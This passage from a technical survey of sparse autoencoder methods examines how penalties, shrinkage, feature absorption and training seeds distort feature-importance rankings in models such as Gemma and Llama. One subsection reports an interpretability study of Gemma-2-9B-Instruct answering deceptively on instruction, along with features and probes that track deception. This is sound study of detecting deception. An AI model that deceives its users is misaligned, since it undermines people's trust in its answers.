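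Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, compute a feature's effect on every token in the vocabulary. They call a feature semantic if its effect is concentrated on a few tokens and its top ten tokens are similar, such as "cold", "frozen" and "ice". On average, 24% of features in Gemma-2-2B and 26% in Gemma-2-9B are semantic. These shares depend on cutoffs that Liu and Deng set at the median of one layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share rises from almost zero in the early layers to over 50% in the last.

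Ablation experiments in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B tested these predictions. Each semantic feature was ablated on the text that activated it most and compared with a non-semantic feature of matched norm that fired at the same position. The median change in the logit of the feature's top token was between 0.8 and 7.1 for semantic features, depending on the layer, and between 0.02 and 0.13 for non-semantic features.

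A feature with little effect on one token's logit can still affect attention. Liu and Deng also multiply decoder directions by the weights of the next attention layer, which determine where the model draws information from. By this measure, some features strongly affect what a position attends to. Removing them changed the attention pattern by a median of at least 43 times as much as removing comparison features did. The comparison features were matched on decoder direction length but not on activation, so some of the gap may come from the selected features firing more strongly.

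The weights determine only a feature's effect per unit of activation. Ranking features over a dataset also requires knowing how often and how strongly they fire.

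## How sparsity penalties shape these measures

Every score so far starts from the feature activations, which depend on both the language model and the sparsity penalty. A stronger penalty can make a feature fire less often or less strongly, change its direction, or replace it with a different feature. The fixed limits in TopK and BatchTopK can have most of the same effects. Part of the difference between two features' scores can therefore come from how researchers trained the autoencoder. Training still needs some pressure towards sparsity, because without it the individual features are arbitrary.

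### Without sparsity, the features are arbitrary

Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, give a short proof for a linear autoencoder, which has no ReLU and no penalty. Let the columns of a matrix W be m perpendicular directions of length one. The activations are z = Wᵀx, and the reconstruction is Wz = WWᵀx. Now rotate the directions among themselves with an m × m rotation matrix Q, so that the new decoder is W′ = WQ. Since QQᵀ is the identity matrix,

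W′W′ᵀ = WQQᵀWᵀ = WWᵀ

Every input has the same reconstruction as before, but the activations are now z′ = Qᵀz. Suppose two features have energies of 0.9 and 0.1, and the product of their activations averages zero. After a 45-degree rotation, both have an energy of 0.5. The total is still 1, but neither feature ranks above the other, and reconstruction error doesn't favor either version.

The same problem affects ReLU autoencoders. Two features with opposite directions can represent positive and negative values along an axis. A dictionary with twice as many features as x has entries can therefore reconstruct x perfectly from any set of perpendicular axes.

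When several sets of feature directions reconstruct the activations equally well, a sparsity penalty favors the set that needs less feature activity. For example, one feature along the first axis can reconstruct the activation vector (3, 0) with an activation of 3. If the axes are rotated by 45 degrees, the reconstruction needs two features with activations of 2.12 each, so both the number of active features and the sum of their activations are higher. If the model's own features fire rarely and independently, an autoencoder trained with this penalty can recover them. In one test in *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) trained an autoencoder on artificial data with four perpendicular features that fired independently, and it learned all four perfectly.

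Even with a sparsity constraint, autoencoders that reconstruct activations well can differ in how they spread information over features. Gupte and colleagues repeatedly trained Pythia-160M on its own output, then fine-tuned a sparse autoencoder on the changed model. Reconstruction largely recovered, as did the performance of classifiers that used all the features. Classifiers that used only the top few features remained worse, which suggests that the same information was spread over more features than before.

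### Activation times decoder length

The original L1 penalty can be reduced without making the features sparser. If we halve a feature's activations and double the length of its decoder direction, its contribution f_i d_i stays the same, but its L1 penalty halves. Repeating this for every feature brings the total penalty close to zero while the same features fire on the same tokens.

Bricken and colleagues closed the loophole by fixing every decoder direction at length one. In April 2024, Anthropic described a different fix, which lets the lengths vary and penalizes the product:

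penalty = λ Σ f_i(x) ‖d_i‖

Halving f_i and doubling ‖d_i‖ no longer changes the sparsity penalty. The team believed this revision to the penalty was the most important change to its training method since *Towards Monosemanticity*.

Strength scores have to multiply a feature's activation by the length of its decoder direction d_i. For example, an activation of 2 with a direction of length 3 makes a larger contribution (6) than an activation of 5 with a direction of length 1 (5). Attribution already includes this length through d_i · g.

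Neither fix makes the same λ equally strong at every layer. The squared error grows with the square of the activation vector's length, but the L1 penalty grows only in proportion to the length. If one layer's vectors are ten times longer than another's, the same λ is effectively a tenth as strong there. *Normalizing Sparse Autoencoders*, a forum post, reports that sparsity varied widely between layers in a single training run. Anthropic reduces this problem by rescaling each dataset so that the average length of its vectors is the square root of their number of entries.

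### Shrinkage

An L1 penalty makes activations too small even when the decoder direction is exactly right. Suppose only one feature is present, with a true strength of s and a direction of length one. The loss is

(s − f)² + λf

Its derivative with respect to f is −2(s − f) + λ, which is zero at

f = s − λ/2

If s is below λ/2, the best activation is zero. With λ = 1, the penalty subtracts 0.5 from the activation of every feature that fires. The table compares three features on tokens where they are present.

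| True strength | Activation | True squared strength | Energy per firing | Leave-one-out error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.5 | 25 | 20.25 | 24.75 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 | 0 | 0 |

The first feature should have 25 times the energy of the second, but the measured ratio is 81. The third never fires, so it looks dead. Leave-one-out error is less distorted, with a ratio of 33 between the first two features. For any feature that fires, this error equals s² − λ²/4. The λ²/4 shortfall is the same for all such features, so it matters little for strong ones.

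Shrinkage can also reverse the ranking of two features. A feature that fires with a true strength of 1 on 10% of tokens should have a mean activation of 0.10, and one that fires with a true strength of 8 on 1% of tokens should have a mean of 0.08. With λ = 1, the measured means are 0.05 and 0.075, so the rarer feature ranks higher.

Scores based on the model's output have the same weakness. Ablation subtracts only the contribution that the autoencoder assigned to the feature. For the feature with a true strength of 1, ablation removes half of the true contribution and leaves the other half in the error term. If the later layers are equally sensitive to the first two features, their attributions differ by a factor of 9 instead of 5.

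*Fixing Feature Suppression in SAEs* (Wright and Sharkey, 2024) derives the same constant reduction in activations and tests it on Pythia-70M. The paper's penalty corresponds to a λ of about 1.02 in the formula above, so it should lower each activation by about 0.51. In the first five of six layers, the reconstructions were on average 84% to 89% as long as the original vectors. Part of this gap comes from reconstruction error, which tends to make a reconstruction shorter than the original even when its scale is right. Shrinkage also explains at least part of it, because the ratio rose to between 92% and 98% when Wright and Sharkey froze the encoder and fine-tuned the decoder without the penalty.

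Stronger features needed proportionally less correction during fine-tuning, as the formula predicts (the correction factor had a correlation of −0.71 with the logarithm of activation strength). But features that fired more often needed more correction (a correlation of 0.79 with log frequency), although frequency doesn't appear in the formula. Wright and Sharkey suggest that interference from other features makes the activations of rare features noisy and too small, and that fine-tuning the decoder can't fix this. So a small correction for a rare feature doesn't necessarily mean that its original activation was accurate.

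Adding λ/2 back to every activation would correct the shrinkage only roughly. It can't restore features that never fire, and activations shrink by exactly λ/2 only when the active features' directions are orthogonal. For two active features whose directions have cosine c, the same calculation shows that each activation shrinks by (λ/2)/(1 + c). With λ = 1, this is 0.33 if the cosine is 0.5, and 1 if the cosine is −0.5.

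### Removing the penalty on strength

Gated autoencoders avoid shrinkage by penalizing only the part of the encoder that decides whether a feature fires. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, measure the remaining bias with

γ = (mean of ‖x̂‖²) / (mean of x̂ · x)

A γ of 1 means no overall rescaling would improve the reconstructions, and a γ below 1 means they are too short. On a one-layer model and Pythia-2.8B, γ was close to 1 for Gated autoencoders. For ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty, it was below 1 and fell further as λ increased. Strong features dominate this average, so γ can understate the effect on weak ones. In the example above, γ is 0.9 for the strongest feature alone and 0.5 for the second.

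Correcting an L1 autoencoder's activations after training isn't enough to match a Gated autoencoder. Rajamanoharan and colleagues froze the L1 autoencoder's directions and trained only a new scale and offset for each feature's activation. This removed the shrinkage but closed only a small part of the gap in how much of the language model's loss each autoencoder recovered. The L1 penalty had apparently produced worse directions as well as smaller activations, so rescaling the scores can't undo all of its effects.

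TopK has no penalty on activation size. To test whether its activations were still too small, Gao and colleagues kept the decoder and the set of active features fixed, then searched for the activations that gave the best reconstruction. The activations rose on average in ReLU autoencoders but not in TopK ones. Adding an L1 penalty to TopK, which can make the top features more reproducible, would again push activations towards smaller values.

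JumpReLU training adds a fixed penalty λ for each active feature, whatever its strength. In the one-feature case, firing removes s² from the squared error, so the loss is lowest when the feature fires at full strength for s above √λ and stays off otherwise. With λ = 0.5, this cutoff is about 0.71. The three features above then have activations of 5, 1 and 0, so the ratio between the first two energies is the correct 25, but the weakest feature still never fires. Removing shrinkage therefore makes strength scores more accurate, but frequency still depends on the penalty.

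### Same model, different frequencies

Anthropic's April 2024 update includes three L1 autoencoders for the same layer of a four-layer model, each with 131,072 features. The fourth column below is the third divided by the second.

| λ | L0 | Sum of activations per token | Average activation of a firing feature | Normalized squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81.6 | 30.4 | 0.37 | 0.095 |
| 5 | 33.2 | 19.1 | 0.58 | 0.163 |
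| 10 | 8.7 | 12.5 | 1.44 | 0.255 |

As λ rises from 2 to 10, the average firing frequency falls by a factor of 9.4, but the mean activation over all tokens falls by a factor of only 2.4. The average activation when a feature fires therefore rises almost fourfold. This is consistent with the shrinkage formula, which describes one feature with a fixed true strength, because a stronger penalty also removes weak firings and changes which features the autoencoder learns. For the same reason, we can't infer from a higher average activation that the language model represents something more strongly.

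Autoencoders with nearly the same L0 can have features that fire at very different frequencies. In June 2024, Anthropic compared an L1 autoencoder with an L0 of 38 and a Gated one with an L0 of 37. The L1 autoencoder had 360 features that fired on more than one token in 1,000, while the Gated one had 4,998. Only 13 of the L1 autoencoder's 360 fired on more than one token in 100. Even if those 13 fired on every token and the other 347 on one in 100, they would account for only about 16 of its 38 active features per token. The rest had to come from features that fired on fewer than one token in 1,000.

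The number of dense features also depends on the type of autoencoder. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found more features with a frequency above 0.1 in TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders than in Gated ones, across a range of sparsity levels on Gemma 2 9B.

### When L0 is too low

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that a wrong L0 produces wrong features, although researchers often treat L0 as a free choice between simpler descriptions and more accurate reconstructions.

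Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's smallest example has five perpendicular features, each present in 40% of the artificial activation vectors, so the true L0 is 2. Feature 0 tends to occur together with each of the other four, which are otherwise uncorrelated. A BatchTopK autoencoder with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. They then started another autoencoder from the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. The directions for features 1 to 4 each picked up a positive component of feature 0. When they made the correlations negative, the components became negative too.

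This mixing reduces the reconstruction error. When the L0 is too low for features 0 and 1 to both fire, adding some of feature 0 to feature 1's direction helps on average, because the two often occur together. In a larger example with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, an autoencoder trained with an L0 of 5 had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary restricted to the same L0. A low error therefore doesn't show that a feature's energy belongs to one thing in the model. The mixing affected every feature, but it was worst for high-frequency features, which would be near the top of many rankings. An L0 of 18 also caused mixing, although many features were still correct.

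Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso look for indirect signs that decoder directions mix features. They take the inner product of each activation vector with every decoder direction. If each direction corresponds to one rare feature, most products should be near zero, whereas mixed directions overlap with more of the inputs. They then sort the products and record the value at a chosen rank, around the middle of the dictionary.

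Chanin and Garriga-Alonso applied this measure to BatchTopK autoencoders with 32,768 features, trained on layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B at many values of L0. The measure rose sharply below an L0 of about 200. On a benchmark of more than 100 tasks, classifiers that used only a few features also performed best near an L0 of 200. The results for Llama-3.2-1B were similar. They conclude that most public autoencoders, which often have an L0 below 100, are too sparse.

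The agreement between the two tests is good evidence against a very low L0, but it doesn't show that 200 is correct. On Gemma-2-2B, the measure reached its minimum in a long, shallow region above 200, so the choice of 200 depends on where the curve bends. Chanin and colleagues' earlier study of first-letter features, which used different autoencoders and tasks, found the cleanest features at an L0 of 25 to 50 in the first half of the same model and 50 to 100 in the second half. The best L0 may also vary between features, since at 750 some directions in Gemma-2-2B seemed to become cleaner while others became more mixed.

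### Absorption

A sparsity penalty can also move part of a general feature's contribution to a more specific feature. Chanin and colleagues found a feature at layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B that fires on most tokens beginning with S but not on "short". A second feature fires on "short" and its variants. The second feature's decoder direction contains only about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as the general feature's does, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of that direction.

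To test whether the model used this component, the researchers ablated the "short" feature in a spelling task. This affected the model's ability to identify the first letter far more than ablating any other feature. When they removed the "starts with S" component from the feature's direction and ablated what was left, the effect was no longer significant. They call this absorption, meaning that the specific feature now performs part of the general feature's role.

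Absorption lowers the sparsity penalty without harming reconstruction. Suppose a general feature has direction p and a specific feature has direction c, where p and c are perpendicular unit vectors and c is present only when p is. If the features fire separately, reconstructing p + c takes two activations of 1. If the specific feature has the direction p + c instead, it can reconstruct the sum perfectly while the general feature stays off, so only one feature is active.

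Chanin and colleagues prove that the sum of activations falls steadily as absorption increases. In their proof, the length of the specific feature's direction grows above one, which lowers the feature's activation relative to its contribution. Even when the penalty accounts for this length, absorption lowers the penalty on a token with both features from 2 to √2 (about 1.41). The fix for decoder scaling therefore reduces the incentive for absorption but doesn't remove it.

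Suppose the general feature is present on 25% of tokens and the specific one on 5%, always with a strength of 1. One of Chanin and colleagues' artificial datasets uses these frequencies, and an L1 autoencoder trained on it learned the absorbed version.

| Feature | Frequency without absorption | Frequency with absorption | Energy without absorption | Energy with absorption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
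| General | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Specific | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The specific feature's energy doubles because the squared length of p + c is 2. The energies sum to 0.30 in both cases. Since reconstruction is perfect, each feature's leave-one-out error equals its energy. The change is larger when many specific features absorb the same general one. Suppose ten of them each occur on a different 2% of tokens. The general feature's energy drops from 0.25 to 0.05, while each specific feature's rises from 0.02 to 0.04. The ratio of the general feature's energy to each specific feature's therefore falls from 12.5 to 1.25, although the language model hasn't changed.

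Absorption can also be partial. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* reports that when the relative strengths of the two features vary, the general feature sometimes fires weakly instead of staying off. Its energy then falls more than its frequency. Absorption can occur even if the specific feature sometimes appears without the general one, depending on the strength of the penalty.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including L1, JumpReLU and TopK versions. It was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, because it counts only cases where the general feature is completely off and a single other feature has a much larger effect than the rest. Absorption rates also differ between features, so we can't correct every frequency by the same percentage. In a BatchTopK autoencoder for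 Gemma-2-2B, *C2R* (2026) reports rates below 0.1 for features representing rare initial letters such as Q, J and X. Across all 26 letters, the rate tended to rise slightly with frequency (rank correlation 0.40), but an ordinary correlation was not significant.

A penalty can also favour the general feature over the specific ones. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, consider a group of related features, such as types of fruit, that share a general direction. Each also has its own component of length α, perpendicular to the others. If k of them are present at once, representing each separately gives no error but costs λk under a penalty on the number of active features. Using only the general direction costs λ and leaves a squared error of α²k. The general direction alone is cheaper when

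λ > α²k / (k − 1)

For two features with α² = 0.5, the boundary between favoring separate features and favoring a general one is at λ = 1. At λ = 0.8, the loss is 1.6 with separate features and 1.8 with the general feature. At λ = 1.2, the losses are 2.4 and 2.2, so the general feature is favored. If only one member of the group is present at a time, the general feature is never favored. In artificial data, TopK autoencoders switched close to the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings. Zhang and colleagues' tests on Pythia-160M compared groups of words within existing autoencoders, so they support the predicted geometry but don't show a feature switching as the penalty changes.

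### Comparing scores across autoencoders

Because of these effects, we can't directly compare a feature's frequency, mean activation or energy across autoencoders trained with different penalties. Scaling every decoder direction to length one removes only the difference in scale. Matching the dictionary size and L0 equalizes the average frequency, but the distributions can still differ as much as they did between Anthropic's L1 and Gated autoencoders. Features' ranks have no units, but shrinkage and absorption can change them too. Leave-one-out error is less sensitive to shrinkage than energy is, but just as sensitive to absorption.

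The sizes of ablation effects are easier to compare across autoencoders, since a 0.1 rise in the same model's loss on the same text means the same thing for any of them. But ablating two features with the same label may remove different vectors. For example, one autoencoder's "starts with S" feature might fire on "short", while another's might not because a more specific feature fires instead. The relationship between how often a feature fires and its ablation effect also differs under TopK.

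Measures of the whole dictionary are safer to compare across penalties. On the same activation vectors, FVU means the same thing under any penalty, and so does the increase in the language model's loss when the reconstruction replaces x. But both measure how much information the dictionary preserves, and at a low L0, a dictionary that reconstructs better can have worse features.

We can compare how well two autoencoders capture a concept by choosing a direction for it in advance, for example from a classifier trained on x, and measuring the mean squared component of each reconstruction along that direction. In the absorption example, this value is 0.25 along p whether or not absorption occurs. The same measurement on x gives a reference value that doesn't depend on any autoencoder, so a shortfall in the reconstruction can reveal shrinkage. Splitting the total among the features shows where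 absorption has moved it, with 0.20 coming from the general feature and 0.05 from the specific one.

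## Whether active features are the ones that matter to the output

Frequency, mean activation and energy take less compute than ablation and attribution, so we could use any of them instead if it ranked features in nearly the same order. The two kinds of score agree to some extent, but part of that agreement follows from how they are calculated.

### Built-in agreement

A feature's attribution on a token is its activation times the model's sensitivity to its direction. An inactive feature has zero attribution, and ablating it has no effect. Any comparison that includes inactive features will therefore show some agreement between activation and effect, even if the two are unrelated among active features.

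The amount of built-in agreement depends on which factor varies more. Suppose activation and sensitivity are independent. If we take logarithms of their absolute values, the product becomes a sum, and the correlation between log activation and log attribution is

σ_f / √(σ_f² + σ_s²)

where σ_f and σ_s are the standard deviations of log activation and log sensitivity. The correlation is 0.71 if both vary equally, 0.32 if sensitivity varies three times as much, and 0.89 if activation varies twice as much. A high correlation may only mean that the features in the sample had very different activations.

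This could explain the best result for activation so far. Over 303 ablations of single features in Pythia-410M, Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, found a correlation of 0.896 between a feature's activation and the measured change in the output. A prediction that took the model's sensitivity into account reached 0.997. For a small change v to the activation vector, the KL divergence between the old and new predictions is about ½ vᵀGv, where the matrix G describes how fast the predictions change in each direction. Ablation makes the change v = −f_i d_i, which gives

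½ f_i² (d_iᵀ G d_i)

If a feature's direction has length one, f_i² is the feature's energy on that token. Energy is therefore a factor in this measure of effect, just as activation is a factor in attribution.

Sarkar and Deka show how much activity alone can inflate a count of influential features. They replaced the trained encoder of a 16,384-feature Gemma-2-2B dictionary with a random one and kept the decoder. Nearly every feature then fired, and the number with attributions above the same threshold rose from 328 to 3,040. The random activations were unrelated to what the decoder directions represent, so a high attribution doesn't show that a feature is meaningful.

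### Wider dictionaries

Sarkar and Deka found that making the dictionary 64 times larger increased the number of features that fire on more than one token in 10,000 from 15,973 to 249,566 (15.6 times as many), but increased the number with an attribution above a fixed threshold only from 328 to 1,427 (4.35 times as many). The share of firing features that passed the threshold fell from 2.1% to 0.6%.

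The choice of threshold determined the starting count of 328. The threshold was the 98th percentile of attributions in the smallest dictionary, so 2% of that dictionary's features passed by definition. Only the growth in the count is informative, and it depends on the threshold. At three and ten times the original threshold, the count grew by factors of 3.1 and 4.4. At 0.3 and 0.1 times, it grew by factors of 12.3 and 21.4, and the growth at 0.1 times was faster than the growth in firing features. Sarkar and Deka had decided in advance that the growth factor should be below 10 at four of the five thresholds, and they report that the test failed. An appendix describes another set of thresholds, from a quarter to four times the original, with growth factors between 4.0 and 4.7 throughout, which is hard to reconcile with the factor of 12.3 at 0.3 times.

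Averaging over the dataset also puts wide dictionaries at a disadvantage. Sarkar and Deka chose autoencoders with similar L0, so features in the largest dictionary fire on average about 1/64 as often as those in the smallest. A feature that fires 1/64 as often needs 64 times the effect per firing to reach the same average. Some of the gap would therefore appear even if features in the wide dictionary were just as influential when they fired. The sample was also small, with 200 prompts of up to 512 tokens, so a feature that fires on one token in 10,000 would fire about ten times at most.

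The result also depends on matching L0. In another series of autoencoders, where L0 rose with dictionary size, the number of features above the threshold grew 88-fold, from 328 to 28,801. Sarkar and Deka reasonably trust the matched series more, but the contrast shows that the number of influential features depends heavily on the autoencoder's sparsity as well as on the language model.

Sarkar and Deka also tested directly whether features that fire more often are more likely to be influential, using 20 autoencoders of four types. Overall, the rank correlation between a feature's frequency and whether it counted as influential was only 0.24, below the 0.70 they had predicted. For TopK it was 0.74. For ReLU autoencoders, Gated autoencoders and annealed ones, whose penalty changes during training, it was between −0.70 and −0.10, which would mean that rarer features were more likely to be influential.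 Sarkar and Deka think TopK differs because its selection rule ties how often a feature fires to how strongly it fires, and strength is a factor in attribution.

These correlations are hard to interpret. If 2% of features pass a threshold, even a score that ranks all of them at the top has a rank correlation with passing of only √(3 × 0.02 × 0.98), or 0.24. A correlation of 0.74 therefore requires either a much looser threshold or a comparison between whole autoencoders instead of features. Comparing autoencoders would leave only about five data points for each type, too few to be confident even of the sign. The results are a reason not to use frequency as a substitute for effect, but they don't establish that rare features generally matter more.

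All these comparisons use attribution to measure a feature's effect. When Sarkar and Deka checked 1,000 features, attribution had a rank correlation of 0.84 with exact patching, which replaces an activation with its value from another input. Among the 5% of features with the highest attributions, the correlation was above 0.95. But attribution's correlation with zero-ablation was only 0.36, and its correlation with mean-ablation was 0.19, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The reported p-value for zero-ablation implies a sample of only about 50 features. Counting the features with high attributions therefore does not measure how many would change the output if removed.

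### The same passage with different questions

In *Beyond Input Activations*, Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) compare mean activation with attribution more directly. They gave Gemma 2 9B Instruct reading-comprehension questions and kept the ones it answered correctly. For each question, they ranked the features of a layer-9 autoencoder once by mean activation over the input and once by attribution to the model's answer. They set the top features in each ranking to zero. The table gives the percentage of answers that still matched exactly.

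| Features removed | Highest mean activation | Highest attribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.8% | 80.5% |
| 10 | 91.8% | 51.2% |
| 20 | 85.5% | 39.5% |
| About 51 | 53.4% | 30.6% |

Mean activation gives some information about a feature's effect on the output. Removing the top 51 features by mean activation lost almost half of the model's correct answers, while removing features from the bottom of either the activation or the attribution ranking left at least 96% of answers correct. But the top sets of about 51 features in the two rankings had only 18% in common, and the difference in their effects was larger in later layers. At layer 31, removing the most active features left 69.5% of answers correct, while removing those with the highest attributions left 6.5% correct. An autoencoder for Llama 3 8B Instruct gave a similar but smaller difference.

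Attribution had an advantage in this test because Shu and colleagues computed it from the same answer they then tried to disrupt, whereas mean activation uses no information about the answer. To see how much this matters, they compared the top features for different questions about the same passage. The sets with the highest mean activation overlapped by 90%, but those with the highest attributions overlapped by only 50%. The passage makes up most of the input, so mostly the same features are active for every question, but which of them affect the answer depends on the question.

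### What activations can't determine

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) proves that data on a model's activations and outputs generally can't determine what an intervention will do, however we analyze the data.

Suppose activation vectors have two entries, which are equal in all our data. One model outputs the first entry and another outputs the second. Their outputs match on all the data, so every statistic computed from the data is the same for both models. But if we raise only the first entry, only the first model's output changes. Changing a single feature often likewise moves the activation vector in a direction in which the data never vary. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, each group of comparable prompts had at most 11 members, so the differences between their activation vectors spanned at most ten dimensions. Nearly all of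 a typical steering direction lay outside that span.

The argument also applies to frequency, mean activation and energy, which don't use the outputs at all. These scores therefore aren't guaranteed to predict how much a feature affects the output, but they may still predict it well in practice, because a trained language model isn't an arbitrary function. When we have the model's weights, we can use a gradient to estimate how the output depends on each feature.

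To measure the gap, Guo and colleagues use a linear probe, which here is a regression of the output on how strongly the last token's activation vector points along a feature's direction. The slope gives a prediction of what an intervention on that feature will do. They prove that the difference between this prediction and the attribution has exactly three sources:

- The probe fits one slope across all prompts, while a small intervention depends on the slope at each prompt. If the output is low on half the prompts, high on the other half, and nearly flat around each of them, the probe predicts a large effect where there is almost none.
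- Other directions vary along with the feature in the data but stay fixed during the intervention. In the two-entry example, a probe on the first entry predicts a full effect even for the model that uses only the second.
- An ablation changes some prompts more than others, and the model's sensitivity can vary too. If a feature has an activation of 10 on half the prompts, where sensitivity is 0, and is off on the other half, where sensitivity is 1, multiplying the averages gives 5 × 0.5 = 2.5. The average of the products is zero.

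The gap was large in all four models tested (GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.1-8B). Among features selected with FDFI, a method that scores how important each feature is for predicting the output while allowing for correlations between features, the median attribution was only 3% to 5% of the probe's slope.

In one example, Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature that FDFI ranked first for this task raised the probability only to 0.353. Ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although that feature's contributions on the prompt were a quarter as long as the first feature's and so had a sixteenth of the energy. The gradient predicted both changes closely. Guo and colleagues chose this example after their main analyses, using a rule that required selection by attribution to beat selection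 by FDFI, so the example illustrates the problem but isn't evidence of how common it is.

Across thousands of single-feature ablations, the gradient correctly predicted whether the answer's probability would rise or fall in 91% to 97% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 17% to 35% for the probe. The probe did worse than chance mainly because it reads only the last token. If a feature is inactive there, the probe predicts no change, which Guo and colleagues count as wrong. They also tried probes that average over all tokens. These nearly always predicted some change, but still disagreed with the sign of the attribution in 16% to 54% of cases. Frequency and energy can't be tested this way because they are never negative and so don't indicate direction.

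Guo and colleagues also selected sets of up to ten features using some prompts and ablated them on others. Sets chosen by attribution had larger effects than sets chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe slopes in all 28 combinations of model and task. They also had larger effects than FDFI's sets in 23 of the 28, but the confidence interval for the average difference included zero. The attribution method had one advantage, which was that it looked for features whose predicted effects added up in the same direction. The other methods scored features individually and could pick features whose effects cancelled out.

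Attribution became less useful as interventions grew larger. When Guo and colleagues steered with single features chosen by FDFI, attribution identified the feature with the largest effect per unit of steering in all 28 combinations at the smallest step. It did so in 16 when the step equaled the feature's largest observed activation, and in 5 when the step was five times that size, compared with about three expected by chance.

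### Features that detect and features that drive

The inputs that activate a feature can also be a poor guide to what it does. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) uses the weights to list the 20 tokens that each feature's decoder direction promotes most, then computes two scores. The input score is the share of the feature's most activating tokens that are on this list. The output score measures how much strongly boosting the feature on a neutral prompt ("In my experience,") raises the probability of a listed token.

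They sampled 100 features from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In the first half of the layers, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Few features scored high on both. A layer-8 feature that detects the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005, and boosting it made the model repeat "school". A layer-22 feature that promotes "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. The input score measures which tokens activate a feature, not how often or how strongly it fires, so these results don't directly test whether a feature's frequency or energy predicts its effect on the output.

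Selecting features by output score improved steering. On a benchmark that rates whether the text contains the intended concept, reads fluently and follows the instructions, the average score rose from 0.293 to 0.546 at one layer of Gemma-2-9B and from 0.387 to 0.470 at another. The two- to threefold improvement that Arad and colleagues report is relative to lower scores that other researchers had published for unfiltered features. Each concept had only one feature, so filtering out low-scoring features also removed their concepts, which makes the remaining average look better.

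Researchers often choose steering features by how closely their activations track a behaviour. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that simply taking the features ranked highest by this kind of measure is suboptimal across several tasks and steering methods.

Ignoring activation altogether doesn't work well either. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma-2-9B-Instruct as it judged factual statements after instructions to answer deceptively. They ranked the features of a layer-20 autoencoder in two ways, neither of which took into account how strongly a feature fires. One ranking used the alignment between the feature's decoder direction and a probe direction that separates true statements from false ones. The other used the gradient of the model's preference for "True" over "False". The top 100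 features in the two rankings had only 12 in common, although chance would give fewer than one.

They then ablated sets of 16 features and counted how often the model's answer changed.

| How the 16 features were chosen | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| Activation and alignment with the probe | 17.6% |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% |
| Alignment with the probe only | 6.1% |
| Gradient only | 5.4% |
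| Random | 0.8% |

Gradients alone did no better than alignment alone, probably in part because a feature can have a large gradient but rarely fire. The most effective set used activation but no gradients. Tiwari and colleagues didn't test attribution, the product of activation and gradient, so the experiment can't show whether it would have done better.

Removing more of the activation vector didn't necessarily have a larger effect. Removing the features most aligned with the probe changed half as many answers as removing the features high in both rankings, even though the first group accounted for more of the vector's length (13.9% compared with 5.7%). Removing that first group mostly changed the probe's output. These results held across five random samples of the data, but they come from one model, one layer and one probe.

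### Represented and used

These results count against activation-based scores only if we want the scores to predict effects on the output. The scores measure what the activation vectors represent in terms of the autoencoder's features, which is sometimes the right target. When researchers compare two sets of documents by how often each feature fires, they want to describe the documents, and it doesn't matter whether the features change the next token. Comparing dictionaries by energy shows whether two autoencoders divide up the same vectors in the same way, which doesn't depend on the later layers. The "primary" feature, for example, is a good detector of a word even though it is useless for steering.

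Which features the model uses also depends on the task. Sarkar and Deka checked their attributions against 56 features that an earlier study identified in Pythia-70M's circuit for subject-verb agreement. On sentences from that task, the 5% of features with the highest attributions included 55 of the 56. On general text, attribution recovered only 4% of them. A low average effect on general text is therefore weak evidence that the model never uses a feature.

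A high activation score doesn't show that the model uses the feature. If a feature fires more on deceptive answers than on honest ones, we can use it to tell the two apart in similar data. But we would have to intervene on the feature before claiming that it makes the model answer deceptively.

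## Whether importance rankings survive retraining

Even an intervention measures only what a feature does in one trained dictionary. An autoencoder's initial weights depend on a random seed, and training with another seed on the same activation vectors can produce a dictionary with different features. If the top-ranked feature has no counterpart in the second dictionary, its score may reflect the first dictionary more than the language model.

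### The sceptical case

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how much two dictionaries overlap when only the training seed differs. They matched the features one-to-one to maximize the average cosine similarity, once using encoder vectors and once using decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with both cosines at least 0.7. Only 30% of features were shared for a layer of Llama 3 8B with dictionaries of about 131,000 features, and 42% for Pythia-160M with dictionaries of 32,768.

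Training more autoencoders reduced the number of unmatched features only slowly. Among nine autoencoders trained on Pythia-160M with different seeds, about 35% of the features in one had no match in any of the other eight. Longer training increased the overlap, but larger dictionaries and more active features per token reduced it.

Many unmatched features also look meaningful. One fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given only that description could predict fairly well where it fires. Yet its cosine similarity with the feature it was paired with in the other dictionary was about 0.1. A researcher who trained only one autoencoder would have no reason to suspect that this feature depended on the seed. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activation vectors, not a complete list of the features the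 model uses.

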